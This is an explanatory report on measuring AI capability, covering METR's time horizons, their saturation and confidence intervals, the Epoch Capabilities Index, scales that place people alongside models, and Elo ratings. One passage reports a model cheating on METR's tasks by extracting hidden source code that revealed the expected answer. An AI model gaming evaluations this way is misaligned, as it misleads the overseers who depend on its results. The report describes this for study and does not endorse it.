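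### Does human time predict difficulty in other kinds of work?

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This was true of METR's original tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success across tasks. METR also scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, such as unstated scoring rules or a changing environment. Each extra feature lowered success on a task by about 8 percentage points below what its length predicted. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 of these features, and it estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

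Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole of METR's enlarged task set, but found almost no relationship among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. A possible reason is that much of the time spent on short tasks has little to do with how hard the task itself is. In METR's recordings, contractors working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

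METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to nine existing benchmarks. Many of them have only a published overall score, which is not enough to estimate both h and β. In those cases METR assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon h that would produce the published score.

On science questions, contest maths and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, so METR's own tasks were not unusual. On tasks that require a model to operate websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. For Tesla's driving software, METR measured the time between interventions by the human driver, which grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

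The human times in this study were based on much weaker evidence than those in the original one. For the MATH benchmark, Kwa attempted 28 questions and used the results to estimate times for each difficulty level. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the estimates came from how long Kwa had taken on similar problems while preparing for job interviews. METR warns that each benchmark's result is noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern. The wide spread between domains is probably real, since errors in human times are unlikely to produce a 40-fold gap.

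METR also found tasks for which a horizon would be meaningless. It had decided in advance to exclude any benchmark on which most models had a β below 0.25, which ruled out questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the real relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which the relevant parts of the video were marked. The length of those parts made no clear difference to its score. A longer video doesn't necessarily mean more work, because a viewer may need to check only two or three moments in it.

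Price was no better at predicting difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, o1's success showed no significant relationship with a job's price, even though more expensive jobs might be expected to take longer and be harder. METR could not explain this, since the jobs seemed similar to tasks whose difficulty human time predicts well. On GPQA Diamond, the science test described earlier, human time stopped predicting which questions models would miss once the models answered nearly all of them correctly. Converting scores to hours therefore can't make a saturated benchmark informative again.

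The broadest later check gives less support for using human working time as the unit. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks from across the US economy. An attempt counted as a success if a manager would probably accept it without edits. Tasks that took people ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. In METR's terms, β was about 0.08, far below the 0.25 at which METR had given up on videos. The workers estimated the task times themselves. Errors in those estimates would flatten the curve but are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference from METR's 0.6.

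Applying METR's formula to this curve gives absurd results, with a 50% horizon of roughly 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. The doubling time is misleading too. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's estimate of seven months. The success rate itself rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, but on such a flat curve even a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot.

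## When models outgrew the timed tasks

METR's scale has no upper limit, but its longest tasks take a person only about 30 hours. This wasn't a problem while the best models failed most of the long tasks. In 2026 the best models began to pass them, and the models' time horizons became much harder to estimate.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which made little difference to the results.

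Adding more long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. On the old set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. On the new set it was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, so the upper end was still more than twice the estimate.

The new set also changed the horizons of older models, although the models themselves were the same as before.

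| Model | Horizon on the old set (minutes) | Horizon on the new set (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for early models and rose for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval estimates how much the result might vary with a completely fresh set of tasks, and METR had kept most of the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rules for choosing them. A model's horizon still depends on which tasks METR picks, even though it is measured in a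 fixed unit, hours.

METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without usable timings at 29% overall and 84% among the long tasks. The human times are therefore least reliable at the task lengths the best models have now reached.

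### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16-hour limit

METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. In early March, it corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

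In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that 12 hours was double the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. But he explains that the interval was so wide that the apparent acceleration could have been due to chance. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

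METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours and thought METR might struggle to create tasks to measure it.

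The enlarged set became saturated in little more than three months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already describes it as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR had a different problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Testers can count such an attempt as a success or a failure, or leave it out. Near the top of the scale, a few attempts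 can change the estimate a lot.

### Why the intervals widen near the top

To see why, suppose a test has ten tasks that each take people 16 hours, a model attempts each task once, and we know that β, the steepness of the curve, is 0.6. We can then calculate the model's horizon from the number of tasks it passes.

| Tasks passed out of ten | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours |
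| 6 | 26 hours |
| 7 | 43 hours |
| 8 | 79 hours |
| 9 | 203 hours |
| 10 | Infinite |

A sixth success adds 10 hours to the estimate, a ninth adds over 120 hours, and a tenth removes the upper limit. Adding hundreds of short tasks would barely help, because models with horizons of 40 hours and 200 hours would both pass nearly all of them.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random selection from its tasks and results, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After doing this many times, it reports the range that contains 95% of the horizons. The horizon rises sharply when a selection leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, but falls by less when it leaves out long tasks that the model passed, as in the table. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the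 estimate.

Saturation is therefore harder to see in time horizons than on a percentage test, where the best scores bunch together. Time horizons can keep rising steeply on a chart after the tasks have stopped separating the models, and only the confidence intervals reveal the problem.

### How passing short tasks can lower a horizon

Near the top of the scale, a model's horizon can also shrink when the model improves. In METR's experiment with Opus 4.6, described earlier, changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes reduced its horizon from 12 hours to 9. A test with tasks of only two lengths, 15 minutes and 8 hours, shows how this can happen. The logistic curve for such a test passes exactly through both success rates.

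| Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 55% | 10.9 hours |
| 99% | 55% | 9.4 hours |
| 92% | 45% | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 45% | 6.9 hours |

A model that passes 55% of the 8-hour tasks has a horizon beyond eight hours. The test has no tasks that long, so we have to extend the curve to estimate the horizon. If the model gets better at the 15-minute tasks, the curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The estimate drops by an hour and a half, although the model is no worse at anything. If a model passes 45% of the 8-hour tasks, its horizon is between 15 minutes and eight hours, and the same improvement raises the estimate, as it should.

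The effect is less tidy in METR's real tasks because they have many lengths, but the cause is the same. Results on short tasks help determine the curve's shape at lengths where there are few results. METR describes a similar effect, in which a model's 80% horizon falls when the model gets better at tasks it rarely passes. METR would prefer a more flexible curve for this purpose, but it wanted a method that people could easily understand. A more flexible curve would still not replace the missing long tasks.

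### The cost of timing people for weeks

METR could in principle add tasks that take 40, 80 and 160 hours. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on one 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so one task would cost $32,000 and 20 would cost $640,000. The real cost would probably be higher, because only about half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks have succeeded.

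An organisation that needed the answer could pay this. Finding people to take the tests might be harder, since Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on one. Testing is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A 160-hour task takes a month of full-time work, and Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

Cotra raises a more basic doubt about whether such tasks measure the same thing. People can't usefully split up the debugging of a single failing test, but several people can often build separate parts of a month-long software project at once, which may be the fastest way to finish it. A long project may therefore consist largely of shorter tasks.

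If all long projects were like this, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size. Some copies of the model would divide up the work and others would carry it out. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need. This would stop projects from counting as harder just because they contain more separate pieces, but the measurement would be even more expensive.

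### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. According to the paper's full title, these abilities also "are getting harder to measure".

The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, although the human times are estimates. It also includes open-ended tasks that require judgment. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

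In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

Models are getting better at designing tests. METR places newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being useful. These ratings don't convert into hours, because a time horizon needs a clear line between success and failure, and on this kind of work the line depends on who is judging.

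The gap between the two kinds of task may come partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, works well in coding and maths because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm. A horizon measured on automatically checked tasks could therefore overstate what models can do in the rest of a researcher's job.

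Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks the company's employees give them than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This would imply a time horizon of only a few hours, well below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

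Part of this difference may come from whose working time each organisation used. In the small comparison described earlier, METR's contractors, who were new to the project, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's two to four hours are the working time of its own researchers, and the same ratio holds, a newcomer would need 10 to 72 hours for the same tasks. The two sets of results might then be compatible. Neither organisation has timed both groups on the same research tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the people rather than the tasks.

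### How much errors in human times matter

METR's method treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and found that including the uncertainty in human times made the models' confidence intervals 14% wider.

Systematic errors matter more. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people's working speeds typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of about 2.3, so an estimate of 12 hours could really be 5 hours or 28. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish the task. For Opus 4.6, this would mean 15 to 18 hours instead of 12.

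The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is again more certain than any single horizon. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 would shift forecasts by about five months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would bias the doubling time. If it did, the long tasks would take an average contractor longer than METR's times suggest, and METR would be underestimating both the best models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. Testing this would require METR to release more data about who attempted which task.

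Even a doubling time that is reliable for the past may not hold in the future. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared four statistical models that fit the Time Horizon 1.1 results equally well but give very different forecasts.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

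Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flat stretch was more than noise by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families, fitting their curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The curve gave better predictions than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods predict nearly the same success rates, so the flat stretch is no reason to distrust those models' horizons.

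Nguyen and Fithian see no guarantee that difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it levels off again between, say, 50 and 200 hours, perhaps because projects of that length consist of similar pieces, a slight improvement could quadruple a model's horizon. If difficulty instead rises steeply over that range, a large improvement might barely change the horizon. To find out, METR would need results on tasks of those lengths, with reliable human times.

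Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that isn't expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the method's own horizons do. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than they measure the length of task a model can do. Researchers can estimate this ability from the models' results alone, without timing anyone, but they then lose the unit that made time horizons easy to understand.

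## One capability scale built from many benchmarks

METR has to pay people to find out how hard its tasks are. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the test results alone. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a right answer follows the logistic curve, with

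x = α × (ability − difficulty)

The slope, α, is how sharply a question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it.

The testers start with only a record of who answered which questions correctly. A computer then adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted chances match those results as closely as possible. Estimates of the students' abilities depend on estimates of the questions' difficulty, and vice versa, but a large table of answers narrows down both. If only the strongest students get a question right, it is probably hard, and a student who gets many such questions right is probably strong. Testers can also compare students who sat different exams, as long as enough other students sat both.

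### How shared models connect benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used the same curve to put AI models and benchmarks on one scale. They worked with each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, because developers often publish only the overall score. Their formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the climb more gradual.

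Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first gets 7.3 tasks right for each one it gets wrong, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so its capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The second gets 0.37 right for each one wrong, which puts it 1 unit below, so the models are 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

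Now suppose the stronger model, Q, also takes a harder benchmark and scores 12%, while a third model, R, takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%. If this benchmark also has a slope of 1, R is 2 units above Q and therefore 5 units above the weakest model, P, although P and R never took the same test. In the table, the scores in brackets are predictions for tests the models didn't take.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
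|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 27% | (0.7%) |
| Q | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| R | 4 | (98%) | 50% |

The example takes the slopes as given. To estimate them, we need at least one more model with scores on both benchmarks. If two models' log odds differ by 1 on the easy benchmark and by 2 on the hard one, the hard benchmark's slope is twice as steep. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

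The scale draws on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would contain. Fitting these scores gives an estimated capability for each model, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

One drawback of using overall scores is that splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering them separately would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers were the same.

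### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty. They also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. The data therefore don't determine where zero is or how large a unit should be. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, the easy common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit is then the improvement that multiplies a model's odds of success on WinoGrande by e.

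Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a different zero and unit, chosen so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

The ratio of two models' capabilities is meaningless because it depends on the scale. In the original paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 1.66 times as much. If we convert the paper's numbers so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, GPT-4 has 125, and GPT-5 has 1.2 times as much. Comparisons between gaps stay the same, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16 in the paper, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both scales. Epoch AI goes further and treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores as well as the logistic curve.

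The index also doesn't meet this report's definition of an absolute measure, because its values depend on which tests and models are in the data. Epoch AI recalculates everything together whenever it adds results, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. METR's time horizons don't have this problem.

### What Ho and colleagues found

The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so their developers were probably only months apart. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks, 95% of their estimates of the annual rise fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the result didn't depend on a few tests.

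A single number per model predicted scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of similar data, which found that most of the variation comes from general capability and a second factor he called "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and maths.

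Capability also predicted METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For OpenAI's o3, which has a capability of 2.51, the formula gives a time horizon of 108 minutes, close to the 110 minutes METR had measured. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. METR's horizons and the combined scale may therefore measure much the same general ability. With capability growth of 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that time horizons double about every four months.

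Part of the progress came from using more computing power to train models, and part from better methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used the same training method but different amounts of computing power. On average, multiplying the computing power by e, about 2.7, added 0.168 units. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year to the best models, as much as multiplying the computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Each year, developers therefore needed roughly a sixth as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. The factor of 6 is very uncertain, since the ranges estimated from the three families together ran from 1 to 50.

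Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers were inflating their models' scores. Models rated 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on ones they don't, a difference equivalent to less than three months of progress. This difference could be due to chance.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. On its own, this is weak evidence of an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. In the real data, the increase was just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

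Later data showed a similar change. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and notes that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while the highest score among models without this ability has risen by 6 points a year.

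The average pace hides differences between developers. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the index by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace didn't change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI systems helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, a year later. The index can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same rise in scores.

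### Current values

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The table adds earlier models from Epoch AI's data. Each recalculation of the index can shift the scores slightly, so differences of about a point mean little.

| Model | Developer | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
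| o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 (by definition) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 166 |

The uncertainty in a model's score is often larger than the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.6 has a range of 152 to 163, and those 11 points equal about nine months of progress at the recent pace. Like the intervals for time horizons, the range extends further above the estimate than below it.

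The models' ranking also depends on the subject. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for maths and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra leads in maths with 170, but its 164 in software engineering is behind Fable 5.1's 167. A maths index of 170 means the model does as well on maths benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 170.

Epoch AI stresses that the index has no maximum, but like METR's time horizons, it needs tests that the best models haven't mastered. For its subject indexes, Epoch AI therefore requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. Adding very hard tests helps only once models start to pass them. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models scored near zero, where the curve is almost flat.

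A high index score doesn't mean a model can do a job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Adding people to the scale

The index compares models only with one another. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds people by treating each group of them as another model. The lab collected human scores from published studies and reran Ho and colleagues' method on the human and model scores together. It also estimated when the best models reached each group's level by drawing a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each date.

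| Group | Members | Capability | Best models reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | Highly educated people from other fields | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | Specialists, usually with or studying for a PhD | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | Experts' combined results | 2.97 | No date given |
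| Top performers | The best individual results | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Domain experts scored level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the comparison is well over a year old. The dates in the table imply that the best models gain about 0.8 units a year on this scale. GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch index, or a little over a year of progress at the recent pace. As a rough estimate, that would put GPT-6 Astra at about 3.7 on this scale, above the committees of experts and below the top performers.

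The same dates show how much the unit depends on the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues had found a gain of 0.55 units a year, but the Policy Lab used a different set of benchmarks and fixed the scale with ScienceQA (a set of school science questions) instead of WinoGrande.

The Policy Lab's 95% confidence interval for when models will match top human performers is May 2027 to March 2028. This interval doesn't account for error in the top performers' estimated score of 4.53, which is based on only two results. One is a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's score of 90% on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. Models already score higher than that on MATH-500, which comes from the same collection, so this result alone would place top performers below GPT-5. The estimate of 4.53 must therefore come mainly from the other result, a top player's score of 90% on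 GeoBench. If the true figure were one unit lower, the forecast would move about 15 months earlier, to the summer of 2026.

The lower levels have problems too. One of the four scores for skilled generalists is 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. That is worse than random guessing, but the test's makers chose questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. This selection exaggerates the gap between the two groups and may account for some of the one-unit difference between them on the scale.

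### Why average people came out above experts

The Policy Lab got this sensible order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, WinoGrande and VPCT, a test of simple physics in pictures. Most of them test common sense or simple puzzles, which are easy for people and have been hard for AI models. With these benchmarks included, average people ranked as more capable than domain experts.

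The difficulty ratings on this scale come almost entirely from AI models' results, because the data covers many models and only a few groups of people. If models do badly on a test, the method rates it as hard for everyone. Three volunteers all got full marks on VPCT, and nine non-specialists averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. Because both benchmarks were rated very hard, these results raised the capability estimate for average people. The experts' estimate did not rise in the same way, because nobody had tested them on these benchmarks. Their scores came from exams such as GPQA Diamond, on which even specialists make mistakes.

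For example, suppose that models find a picture test and a science test equally hard, so both have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. Suppose also that average people score 95% on the picture test and 25% on the science test, while experts score 95% and 75%.

| Tests taken | Average people | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average people take only the picture test, experts only the science test | 4.9 | 3.1 |
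| Both groups take both tests | 2.4 | 3.7 |

If each group takes a different test, average people are rated 1.8 units above experts, although they would never beat the experts on either test. Once both groups take both tests, the experts are rated higher. But the capability of 2.4 for average people still predicts a score of 60% on each test, when they would get 95% on one and 25% on the other.

The Policy Lab applied a similar fix to its real data. Wherever average people had scored above 90%, the researchers assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. This moved most of the expert groups above average people, but average people still came out too high. The Policy Lab attributes this to missing data, since nobody has tested average people on the hardest benchmarks. More data would probably correct the order, but as the example shows, one number still would not fit people's scores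 on both kinds of test.

A single scale assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone. This is roughly true among people, since someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or place. It is also roughly true among AI models, perhaps because their developers train them in similar ways. But people and AI models find different things hard. So a scale whose difficulty ratings come from AI models can't be trusted to rank people, unless its tests have the same order of difficulty for both.

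Removing the eight benchmarks makes the scale more consistent, but it also favours models because it discards tests on which people do especially well. The finding that models passed domain experts in 2025 applies only to technical and scientific questions with definite answers. The Policy Lab acknowledges this and is working on a version with several scales. A person could then be ahead on one scale and a model on another, and the overall gap would depend on how much weight each scale got.

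### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic uses a version of the Epoch index to track its models, including unreleased ones. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced this version in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and calculates it from public and internal benchmarks.

The index also appears in a debate about how to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning.

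Kaplan's post shows trends in both loss and the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which should make it the better model, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit based only on loss would not have reflected these differences. But the index could exaggerate them if developers use reinforcement learning mainly to improve the skills that benchmarks test.

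Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including general capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Epoch AI's public index has no results for such models, so its highest score can lag behind the models that leading companies already have.

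## Ratings from head-to-head contests

People were hard to place on a capability index because few had taken the same tests as the models. Contests avoid this problem when people and machines play each other or attempt the same problems under the same rules. The usual way to turn the results into a number is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo invented and the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960.

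### How an Elo rating works

Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If A and B are the two ratings, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A win scores 1 point and a draw scores half a point, so the expected score is the share of points A should earn over many games. The formula is the logistic curve again, written with powers of 10. Item response theory uses the same equation, with questions in place of opponents.

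A's expected score divided by B's is 10^((A − B)/400), so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 700 points means odds of 10^1.75, or about 56 to 1, which is an expected score of about 98% (56/57).

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 700 | 56 to 1 | 98% |

After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected score. For top chess players the multiplier is 10. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too low will do better than the formula predicts, so the rating will rise until the predictions match the player's results.

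### Strength, which has a zero

Elo's formula is a version of a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and player A's chance of beating player B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in 75% of games. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points and a doubling adds about 120.

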